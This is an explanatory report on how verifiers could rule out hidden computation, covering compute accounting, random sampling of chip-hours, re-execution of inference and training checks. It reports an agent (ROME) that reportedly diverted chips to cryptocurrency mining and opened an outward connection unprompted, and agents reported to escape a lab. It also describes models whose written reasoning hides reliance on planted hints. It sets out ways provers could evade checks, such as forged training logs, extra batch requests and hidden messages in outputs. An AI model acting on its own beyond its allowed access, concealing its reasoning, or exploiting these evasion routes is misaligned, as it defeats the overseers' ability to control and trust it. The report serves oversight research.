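# Verifying the absence of hidden computation in AI systems and data centers

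## What is hidden computation, and what would it mean to rule it out?

Hidden computation is computing work that matters but is missing from an account of what a machine did. It arises in two settings in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI). A company may truthfully tell an inspector that its data center spent the month answering customers' questions, but omit that some of the same chips were also training a new model. Or a language model may write out its reasoning and then give an answer that was determined by something missing from that reasoning. In both cases, an outsider can often check what the account contains, but it is much harder to show that the account is complete.

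Most of the vocabulary comes from proposals for checking compliance with rules and treaties on AI. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to check claims about AI systems, and lists checking computing workloads as an open problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party whose computing is being checked, usually the data center's operator, though it can be a government answering for companies on its territory. The verifier checks the prover's claims without trusting the prover. Declared work is the computation that the prover says it ran. A second, undeclared run would defeat rules such as a halt on developing a risky model or a requirement to test a model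 before mass release.

### Who might run an undeclared process

The operator is the obvious suspect because it has the chips and staff and may have a motive. An employee with access or an intruder could also run a private job. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) reports a warning from CNCERT, a Chinese cybersecurity watchdog, that malicious "skills" (add-ons for AI systems) can trick users into running software that mines cryptocurrency. Mining earns cryptocurrency in return for computation, so a thief can profit from stolen chip time immediately.

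An AI agent can do the same without anybody's permission. An agent is a program in which a model uses tools and runs code to carry out a task with little supervision. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes such a case involving an agent model named ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or a break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. It could see in the logs that the agent had started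 those calls. Without instructions to do so in any task prompt, the agent had diverted graphics chips to mining and, in one instance, opened a connection from inside the cloud that could give an outside machine a way in.

The case deserves some caution because the report includes no logs and doesn't say how much capacity was diverted. It is also unclear which model acted, since the passage appears in a chapter on collecting training data but attributes the behavior to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a later stage. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wide audience, but neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions. A later statement attributed to the team gave a milder account, in which a model doing a security audit had simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox. In a story AsiaOne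 carried as *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026), Reuters reporters who reviewed more than 200 documents found no evidence that agents running on Chinese models had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. The same story notes that agents from the American company OpenAI did escape a laboratory in 2026 and hacked the platform Hugging Face.

Even on a cautious reading, the ROME report shows how an honest operator could give an inspector an incomplete declaration. If an inspector had asked the team that night for a list of its jobs, the team could have left out the mining in good faith. The first sign of trouble came from a network firewall rather than the training curves.

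### Chips, operations, tokens and error rates

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by running the model on a large amount of data. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. Both run on accelerators, chips that do many multiplications at once, and both consist of floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or one multiplication. A training job can therefore run on a cluster that serves customers.

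Language models handle text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. A forward pass, one run through the model's layers, produces one token. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter, and training takes six per parameter for each training token. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to write a token. Training it on 1.5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 1.5 trillion, or 7.2 × 10²², operations.

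Verifiers also need a way to hold a prover to its records without seeing them, since those records include trade secrets. They can use a commitment, in which the prover runs a file through a hash function to produce a short string of digits and gives the verifier only the string. If the prover later has to show the file, the verifier computes the string again and gets a different result if the file has been altered. A commitment can't detect anything the prover left out of the record in the first place.

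Few checks give a certain answer, so two rates matter. The detection rate is the share of hidden runs that set off an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest periods that do. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for training in the simulated electricity use of data centers whose operators had declared only inference. When the operator did not try to hide the training, their method caught at least 96% of the training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

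The evidence for a negative claim is the absence of an alarm. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When no alarm sounds, the odds that a hidden run took place are multiplied by (1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*). With the figures above, that factor is 0.04 / 0.99, or about one twenty-fifth, so a verifier who began with a 20% suspicion should end with one of about 1%. This result depends on *d*, which holds only for a particular kind of opponent. If concealment lowers the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, the factor becomes one and the absence of an alarm provides no information. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which tests a monitor on the current that a chip draws, found conditions in which detection of a hidden training run fell to zero and the monitor also raised no alarm on declared work. A verifier in that position would see no alarms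 and could not tell that the monitor had stopped working.

### A true list and a complete list

Baker and colleagues ask that declarations be both correct and complete (free of omissions). Their framework has a separate subgoal for each property because a prover can satisfy one and fail the other.

A cluster of 1,000 accelerators has 720,000 chip-hours available over 30 days. Suppose its operator declares 400,000 chip-hours for serving a chatbot, 200,000 for serving a coding assistant and 70,000 for testing software. The verifier reruns samples from each job on its own machines (re-execution) and finds that every result matches. All three entries are true, but they add up to 670,000 chip-hours, leaving 50,000 undeclared. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it could perform 7.2 × 10²² operations in those undeclared hours, exactly the number needed for the 8-billion-parameter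 training run worked out above.

If the declared jobs add up to less than the cluster's capacity of 720,000 chip-hours, the chips may have stood idle for the rest, or they may have run undeclared work. Re-running more samples cannot settle which, because the samples come only from the list of declared jobs. Undeclared work is possible even if the declared hours add up to exactly 720,000, since the operator may have listed 400,000 hours for a chatbot that needed only 350,000. To establish that the list is complete, the verifier also needs to know how much computation the cluster could have done and how much the declared jobs required.

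The same gap exists in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a stray remark that the answer is C. The model writes three accurate sentences in favor of C and picks it. A reader can confirm each sentence and still not learn that the remark led the model to choose C. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts experiments of this sort on models that are now old. The models usually chose the planted answer and justified it, and almost never mentioned the hint, although they would often have chosen differently without it. The paper also describes models that wrote down a mistaken step but still reached the right answer, so the written reasoning contained an error and omitted whatever corrected it.

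Newer models still do this. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. Such figures may somewhat overstate how often models leave out the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a comparison of 12 models, counts reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint explicitly, and warns that its classifier can miss an indirect acknowledgement. The problem also appears without planted hints, which are artificial. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". It also adds its own cases in which the chain of thought omits important parts of the decision.

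*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a definition for models that is close to the one for data centers. Information should pass from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer. If some of it goes directly from prompt to answer, the text no longer represents the computation that produced the answer. The paper's three criteria are that the chain of thought determines the answer (sufficiency), that changing it changes the answer (necessity), and that it captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer (completeness).

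The parallel between clusters and models is limited. A cluster has a countable number of chip-hours, and an inspector can hope to account for nearly all of them, but a model can't be expected to describe the 16 billion operations behind each token, most of which handle grammar, recall and bookkeeping. Completeness for a model therefore has to mean that nothing *consequential* is missing, and someone must decide what counts as consequential. The worry is invisible reasoning, which is computation that affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the text. Experiments are needed to determine how much of it a model can do.

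### Three routes

A verifier can try to rule out hidden computation through compute accounting, monitoring or interpretability. Compute accounting matches all the available chip time and operations to verified uses. Whatever it cannot match is the slack, the most that could be hidden. Monitoring examines traffic over a system's connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture, hash and timestamp all traffic into and out of a data center, so that the prover must later show, on request, that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Its counterpart to slack is the unexplained remainder, the internal activity that its methods do not account for. The three approaches support different conclusions about what is absent. Accounting can at best put a ceiling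 on hidden operations, and monitoring can exclude jobs that had to communicate over the links it covers. Interpretability could exclude only processes that its methods would recognize.

### Why a negative claim needs a place, a period and a size

The claim that there is no hidden computation is too broad for anyone to test, but a claim limited to a particular size of run, set of chips and period can be tested, at least in principle. An example is "No undeclared run above 10²³ operations took place on these 1,000 chips in November."

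The place matters because a check covers only the hardware it can reach. The fingerprinting proposal explicitly covers only a given cluster and excludes undeclared hardware elsewhere, so even a perfect result would not rule out a second cluster nearby. Baker and colleagues argue that a prover with something to hide will choose the part of the regime where it is least likely to get caught, so the whole regime is roughly as good as its weakest part.

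The period a claim covers matters because small gaps accumulate. A training run can save its progress, stop and resume later. The 50,000 unexplained chip-hours in the example fall below the 10²³ limit in any one month, but over twelve such months they add up to about 8.6 × 10²³ operations. A claim that treats each month separately excludes much less than it seems to, unless it also limits the running total.

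Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips used over multiple months. One reason is that a lower threshold would take inspectors into small clusters and even consumer hardware. Another is that verification tends to rely on random samples and approximate measurements, so a small violation may be indistinguishable from noise. Two violations just under the threshold, such as one using spare time in a declared cluster and another using a secret cluster, can also add up to one above it. They therefore suggest a safety margin, such as setting each separate threshold at half the overall limit. The mining in the ROME report may well have been too small to detect under this approach. That would be acceptable if the rule is meant to limit frontier training, where a little stolen chip time is tolerable, but not if it is meant to guarantee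 that no agent is acting on its own.

A claim that a model does no hidden computation needs limits of the same kind. It has to specify the model, the type of task, the number of tokens over which the model might carry information without writing it down, and how much hidden reasoning would be too much. No unit for measuring reasoning is yet as well established as the FLOP.

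## Can a full account of chip time rule out a hidden job?

The argument for compute accounting is that every job uses chip time. If a verifier knows every chip in a data center, knows how many hours each one was available, and can match all those hours to work it has checked, then no chip time was left for a hidden job. The main advantage of this approach is that the verifier doesn't need to know what a hidden job looks like, because any hidden job would leave some hours unmatched.

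Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a procedure in which a data center keeps a registry of what its chips do and the verifier confirms that the registry is correct, for example by re-executing part of the declared work. The operator then demonstrates that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Scher and Thiergart warn that this last step is "non-trivial" for most methods of classifying chip activity. The remainder is a small difference between two very large numbers, the chip-hours available and the chip-hours accounted for, so an error of a few percent in either can amount to a lot of computing. Inspectors of nuclear material use similar accounting, but they can weigh the uranium again, whereas nobody can inspect an hour of chip time that has passed.

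### The four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals:

- **1A:** The prover generated its declared models and their outputs in the way it claims.
- **1B:** The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as an acceptable result on a safety test.
- **2A:** The prover has accounted for the use of its known data centers.
- **2B:** Nobody has secret data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could carry out a violation.

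Compute accounting serves subgoal 2A, but it depends on subgoal 1A to keep invented or padded jobs out of the records and on subgoal 2B to cover sites that have no records.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides audits of AI companies in a similar way. Auditors have to check that the computing they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that no computing happens out of their sight. Lifland argues that nearly every rule to slow AI development needs both checks, including rules that don't mention computing. For example, a company required to monitor its models could do so on the chips that auditors can see and switch the monitoring off elsewhere.

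A simpler account of chip time would list only one allowed computation, such as running the language model Llama 3.3 70B. The post *notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether owners could use cryptography to prove that their chips did little else. Even that account might hide something important because, as the post acknowledges, enough inference could produce training data for a more capable model.

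### Busy chips with unused arithmetic

A verifier can keep the account in chip-hours or in operations. Chip-hours are easier to count, because a data center has to assign its chips to jobs anyway. But a chip can be busy for a whole hour while using only a small part of its arithmetic capacity.

Engineers define utilization as the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into useful work on the model. The "GPU utilization" shown by common monitoring tools is a weaker measure, the share of time in which the graphics processing unit was running anything at all. Companies seldom publish utilization figures for their newest systems. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it trained in 2024 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. More than half of the chips' arithmetic capacity went unused, although they were at work throughout.

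Generating text uses even less of a chip's computing capacity. To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 210 tokens a second. At 16 billion operations per token, that comes to 3.4 × 10¹² operations a second, or about a third of 1% of the chip's peak of roughly 10¹⁵. Operators raise this share by serving many users at once, because the chip can then produce a token for each of them every time it reads the parameters. With 32 users, it can reach at most about 11% of its peak.

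Figures from a real service are in the same range. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in early 2025 that a server with eight Nvidia H800 chips generated about 14,800 tokens a second on average. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the rule of thumb gives 1.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 7% of the server's peak for the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used. The rule omits the computation that relates each token to earlier text, which might double that figure, but most of the server's arithmetic capacity would still be unused.

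A hidden job could not simply use this spare arithmetic capacity. The capacity is usually idle because the chip is waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. A second job would need its own memory and would compete for the same connections, so it would often slow the declared job down.

The gap also makes it hard for a verifier to tell how long a declared job should have taken. Suppose a training job could run at 43% utilization, but the operator reports that it ran at 38%. Both figures are within the range Meta published, but at the lower one, about 12% of the declared time is more than the job needs. Rerunning samples of the job wouldn't reveal this, because the results would still match. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best utilization for a given job on a given cluster as an open problem, along with estimating the job's physical signature, such as its power use.

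Their analysis also covers duplicated operations. Training software, for instance, often discards intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later. In the extreme case, this adds a whole extra forward pass, which raises the count from six operations per parameter and token to eight. A verifier who expected six would find a third more arithmetic than expected from the declaration, although all of the extra would be legitimate recalculation.

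### How much fits into a small slack

The maximum number of operations a hidden job could perform is the number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization × time × slack. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilization. A hidden job could therefore perform up to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if the slack is 1%, and about 1.9 × 10²⁵ if it is 6%.

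Those amounts are large compared with the thresholds in current and proposed rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a slack of 6% would allow nearly twice that in the 90 days. California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 16 months with a slack of 6%. In 2025 Scher and others proposed an international ban on training above 10²⁴ operations and on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) above 10²³. A slack of 1% would be enough to exceed either limit within the 90 days.

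DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the 1% slack. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵, about twice the 6% slack. The largest runs since then have used far more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 6% slack, the example cluster would need more than six years to hide a run of that size. An account with 6% slack could therefore rule out a secret run the size of Grok 4 in one quarter, but not one the size of V3.

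These figures assume that a hidden job could use the slack as efficiently as declared work uses the rest. Slack made up of scattered minutes on thousands of chips is much less useful for training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly. But 6% of the example cluster could also be 6,000 chips that work only on the hidden job. Scher and Thiergart worry that advances in distributed training will let groups of about 5,000 chips join in one large run. They also list algorithmic progress as a difficulty, because it lets a developer do more with the same number of operations.

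The account leaves more computation unexplained if the verifier has to keep it in operations instead of chip-hours. The example cluster has a peak capacity of 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations over the 90 days, so each percentage point of error in the verifier's estimate of attainable utilization leaves another 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, more than twice as many as a 1% error in the chip-hours.

### Sampling chips and moments

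The example cluster has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, too many to check one by one, but a random sample can be quite small. Let *p* be the share of chip-hours that went to something other than what the account states. If the verifier draws *n* chip-hours independently at random, they all match the account with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one that doesn't is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is about 95%.

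The size of the cluster doesn't appear in the formula. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses the same calculation for records of network traffic, where 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of records, however much traffic there is. For the example cluster, the requirements look like this:

| Threshold, in operations | Slack that would reach it in 90 days | Random checks for a 95% chance of detection |
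|---|---|---|
| 10²³ (proposed ban on fine-tuning) | 0.03% | about 9,300 |
| 10²⁴ (proposed ban on training) | 0.3% | about 930 |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 3% | about 92 |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 32% | 8 |

Even the strictest limit needs fewer than 10,000 checks, which the parties to a treaty could plausibly pay for. The difficulty is in the formula's assumptions.

The formula assumes that a check on a bad chip-hour always exposes it. If a check succeeds only a fifth of the time, 300 checks have a 45% chance of finding a 1% diversion, and if the operator has a disguise that always works, more checks don't help. The formula also ignores false alarms. If one honest chip-hour in a hundred fails its check because of a glitch, 95% of 300-check audits of honest operators will produce at least one failure, so a failed check doesn't prove cheating. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* recommends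 testing the system beforehand to learn the typical false positives and their causes. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps that require progressively more disclosure and end in a finding of either technical error or malice.

The draws also have to be independent, unpredictable, and spread across both chips and times. Suppose the verifier picks 10 chips and checks each at 30 different hours, for 300 checks in total. If the hidden job occupies the same 1,000 chips all quarter, the chance of catching it is only about 10%, because at least one of the 10 chips has to be among those 1,000. If the verifier instead picks 10 moments and checks 30 chips at each, a job that takes over the whole cluster for 1% of the quarter, about 22 hours, would escape nine times out of ten.

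Most importantly, the verifier has to sample from all the chip-hours that exist, not only those in the operator's records. In the earlier example, the operator's list left out 50,000 of the cluster's 720,000 chip-hours, so no sample of the list could include them. If the verifier sampled from all 720,000, 42 draws would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chip-hours. Sampling this way requires an independent count of the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start on that immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed.

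The verifier then needs evidence of what the chosen chip was doing at the chosen moment, which is much harder to get. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. Even the H100 lacks sealed logs, and anyone with privileged control of the host computer, which in a data center means the prover's staff, can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) nevertheless counts the amount and allocation of computing among the things that can be verified now or in the near future, which may be right if the operator cooperates.

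One remedy is to put the recording equipment outside the prover's control. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor, mounted next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that saves snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared work. They thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips. Network taps would also provide independent records, but only of traffic.

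A hidden job is easier to rule out when the owner of the chips helps the verifier. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist study AI developers who split or alter their jobs to avoid regulation. They judge that detection is probably feasible, but they base their method on what cloud providers can realistically do. A provider that is itself the prover would have no reason to use the method honestly.

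### A proposal to audit AI companies

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose applying compute accounting to entire companies. Frontier developers would shift computing away from research that makes models more capable, and would prove this through regular disclosures checked by outside auditors.

Each company would log every workload in a database with its GPU-hours, chip type and time window. For a research job, the entry would also include the owner, the code and datasets, the agent, if any, that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that it started. For inference, it would include the access key, the model, the tokens, and whether the output feeds into training. The company would also keep a transcript, except for customers whose agreements forbid it to retain their text. Recording the links between jobs and agents is a sensible response to cases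 like the ROME agent's reported cryptocurrency mining, but it would have helped there only if the logging software had registered the mining as a workload.

The company would next express the capacity of its different chips in a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI and human reviewers would sort the workloads into capabilities research and everything else, and the company would estimate how much of its computing capacity was idle. It would publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. In an example disclosure, capabilities research takes 64% of the total, serving customers 19% and idle chips 7%.

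The idle figure covers spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in service, all of which are normal. But in 7% of the example cluster's chip-hours over 90 days, the chips could perform 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's threshold. An estimate of idle time based on the company's own logs can't show that the chips were idle.

In its disclosure, the company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it does not count as capabilities research, picking them at random in proportion to the computing they used. If 10% of the computing in that category really went to capabilities research, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it. At 1%, the chance falls to 26%. A reader would still have to recognize the project as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define crisply, and much work improves both safety and performance.

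They do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Two of the problems that worry them most could arise without explicit deception. A company might count capabilities research as something else, or rely on computing outside its own account. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, gives an example of the second problem. An outside firm could use a company's publicly available model to generate training data and send the data back, and the company's books would show this as ordinary service to a customer.

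Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error within about 6% even under strong pressure. This is a projection for a proposed system, and in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail. The estimate also has to cover very different kinds of error. Random checks on chips can quantify the workloads that never reached the database, but no comparable method exists for errors that come from disagreement over what counts as capabilities research or from computing that another company did.

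Whether a 6% error is acceptable depends on the rule. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by roughly a year. If the 6% is a share of the company's total computing, a company that declared 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the slowdown but not eliminate it. Under the earlier AI Futures Project proposal, companies would devote at least 70% of their computing to outside customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for capabilities research, which is less than the 6% error.

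As a company grows, accounting for the same percentage of its chip time becomes less useful for checking a limit on the size of a single training run. If a company has a million chips like those in the example, 6% of their time over 90 days is enough for 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, well above California's threshold. To rule out a hidden run above 10²⁵ operations, the auditors would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the company's chip time.

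## How can the declared work be checked?

Auditors who want to account for nearly all of a company's chip time need reliable entries, because a false entry can hide other work. Suppose the operator of the 1,000-accelerator cluster in the earlier example lists 400,000 chip-hours for a chatbot with 70 billion parameters but serves customers with an 8-billion-parameter model. Each token then takes 16 billion operations instead of 140 billion. If chip time falls in proportion, about 354,000 of the 400,000 hours are free for other work, but the account still attributes them all to the chatbot. An operator could also invent customers, or run extra requests alongside real ones. Verifying that nothing else ran therefore depends on verifying that the prover generated its declared outputs in the way it says, which is Baker and colleagues' subgoal 1A.

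### Re-executing inference

The prover first commits to its records. For each request, the record holds the prompt, the answer, a fingerprint of the model, the software settings and a random seed. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random, and the seed makes those picks repeatable. To commit to millions of records at once, the prover can hash each record, hash the results in pairs, and continue until one short string remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, fixes every record but lets the prover later reveal one without showing the others.

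The verifier then draws records at random. It must do this after the prover commits, because a prover who knew the draw in advance could do honest work on those requests alone. As with chip-hours, the number of records it needs to draw doesn't grow with the total.

Next, someone has to rerun the sampled requests, which means handling the prover's weights (its model's parameters) and its customers' text. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a mutually trusted data center, one that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak the weights or the text, and admit that this would be hard to achieve. The rerun can be quicker than the original because the chatbot had to generate its answer one token at a time, while the verifier already has the whole answer and can feed it through the model in one pass to see what the model would have predicted at each position.

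Finally, the verifier compares the two results. If the operator used the 8-billion-parameter model, many of the tokens in the answer will differ from those the larger model produces. Even an accurate record usually doesn't match perfectly, although in theory it should.

### Why honest results differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

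A GPU adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates. It splits the sum into pieces and works on them in parallel. The split depends on the chip type, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests in the same forward pass. A different split can change the result slightly because the rounding differs. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size changed the numbers by up to about 0.0000001 at 32-bit precision and 0.0001 at 16-bit.

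Differences this small rarely change an answer. With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens usually come out the same on a rerun. But when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the text after it may be different. A verifier who required identical text would often accuse honest operators.

### Accepting small differences

One solution is to accept small differences, up to a set tolerance. In TOPLOC, a method that the company Prime Intellect published in 2025, the prover stores a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier then checks that its own values are close enough to the prover's. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms.

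DiFR, which Karvonen and colleagues published the same year, compares the tokens themselves with those from a trusted rerun that uses the same seed. The researchers tested it on a model whose operator had secretly compressed the parameters to 4 bits each. Given 300 tokens, it rated a randomly chosen dishonest record as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one more than 99.9% of the time. A variant that uses the model's internal values did as well with two tokens.

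These error rates are very good, but they apply to substitutions, which alter the output by more than honest rounding does. They don't cover an operator who stays within the tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists three things such an operator might do: hide messages in the outputs, modify the software without reporting it, or add undeclared requests to a batch. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much information hidden messages could carry, in a study of how to stop a thief from smuggling a model's weights out in its answers. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their check reduced this information to less than 0.5% of what could leave without the check, at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, so the theft would take over 200 times as long.

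The undeclared requests are the bigger worry for an account of chip time, because a chip that is waiting for its memory can often process a few more requests in the same pass while adding little time. The declared answers would be correct and the chip-hours would add up. The extra requests might leave no trace except a different pattern of rounding, which a tolerance-based check treats as noise.

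### Matching every bit

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that most of this noise is not random. In experiments with two common, unmodified programs for running models, repeated runs matched bit for bit as long as the chip type, software, numerical format, batch size and division of the model among chips stayed the same. Different cards of the same type also produced identical results. True randomness appeared only where parallel parts of a chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. This occurred in software for some models with parameters compressed to integers, and switching to other software removed it for one such model.

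The operator can keep running its models as it does now, but it needs to record the chip type, the exact weights, how the model is divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size for each forward pass. The first four seldom change, and the batch size is a single whole number. With all five, the verifier can expect an identical result when it reruns the work and treat any difference as a failure. An earlier approach made results independent of batch size but reduced throughput by about 20%.

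The verifier doesn't need the prover's kind of chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In a test on one block of a 4-billion-parameter model, with 4,000 tokens of text, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values exactly. Emulation is slow, but checking only a sample of the work limits the computation needed. Checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three server processors could do that many operations in a day, but the extra work of imitating a GPU raises the number to thirty or more.

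If the verifier checks answers exactly, rounding provides evidence of how the job ran. If an operator declares a batch of 32 but runs 40, the declared answers may differ in their last digits from those a batch of 32 would produce, and the verifier can then see that the record is false. Cankaya concludes that recording the batch size removes any plausible deniability about the numbers.

The measurements in the same paper suggest that this claim is too strong. Some neighboring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results during text generation. When the model was reading a prompt, batch size stopped affecting the results once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens. The average prompt in the usage data that Cankaya cites is about 5,400 tokens, so for a typical request, adding another prompt to the batch might not change the results at that stage. The check is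 more sensitive during text generation, because different batch sizes gave identical results less often as texts grew longer.

The choice of software also affects reruns. DeepSeek built its V4 models with routines that give the same result at every batch size, which makes reruns easier but removes the evidence of extra requests. Cankaya points out that a treaty could require software whose rounding does depend on batch size. In Cankaya's tests, the text of the other requests in a batch never affected the result, but *Signed but Steerable* found that with one 8-bit method, results moved by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in the batch. With that method, a verifier would need the whole batch to reproduce a single answer.

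Even a perfect match verifies only the work that affects the results being compared. Re-execution can't detect a separate job that takes turns with the chatbot on the same chip, because that job doesn't change the chatbot's results.

### Checking a training run

Training is harder to check because each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. A verifier relying on re-execution alone would have to repeat the whole run to confirm the final model. The usual solution is for the prover to save checkpoints of the parameters at intervals and for the verifier to rerun a few of the segments between them.

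Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021, mainly to settle who had trained a model. The prover kept a log of checkpoints, data and settings. The verifier reran the stretches where the parameters had changed most and accepted any result close enough to the logged one. That tolerance was a serious weakness. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues produced false logs that passed the check and took less computation than the training they described. In 2023, Fang and colleagues found forgeries that took even less computation and worked across different verifier settings. They argued that the scheme can't be proved secure until open questions in deep learning theory are answered. A forged log could provide cover for a hidden job, because it accounts for a lot of chip time that the prover never spent on the declared run.

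Shavit adapted the idea to treaties in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer would hand over a training transcript (the data, code and checkpoints), which would have to agree with snapshots the chips had saved during the run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud then tested ways of checking such transcripts in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) and caught all the attacks known from the work on proof-of-learning. This is encouraging, but a well-funded government would presumably look for new attacks.

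In 2024, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh tried to do without the tolerance. In their method, the trainer calculates at a higher precision than it needs, rounds after intermediate steps, and records which way it rounded when the choice was close, so that an auditor with a different chip can round the same way. Three types of Nvidia GPU reproduced the training exactly for two models that are tiny by current standards, an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

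The more recent *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports that forcing a fixed order of operations slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. Larger models often need several chips to share the work of each layer and combine their results over the links inside a server. The existing settings that make this step repeatable cut bandwidth by 64% to 89%, and the custom software that might avoid the loss is still only a proposal. Developers have their own reasons to solve this, since repeatable runs are easier to debug. Cankaya, whose experiments covered only inference, notes that DeepSeek already prefers deterministic routines for training.

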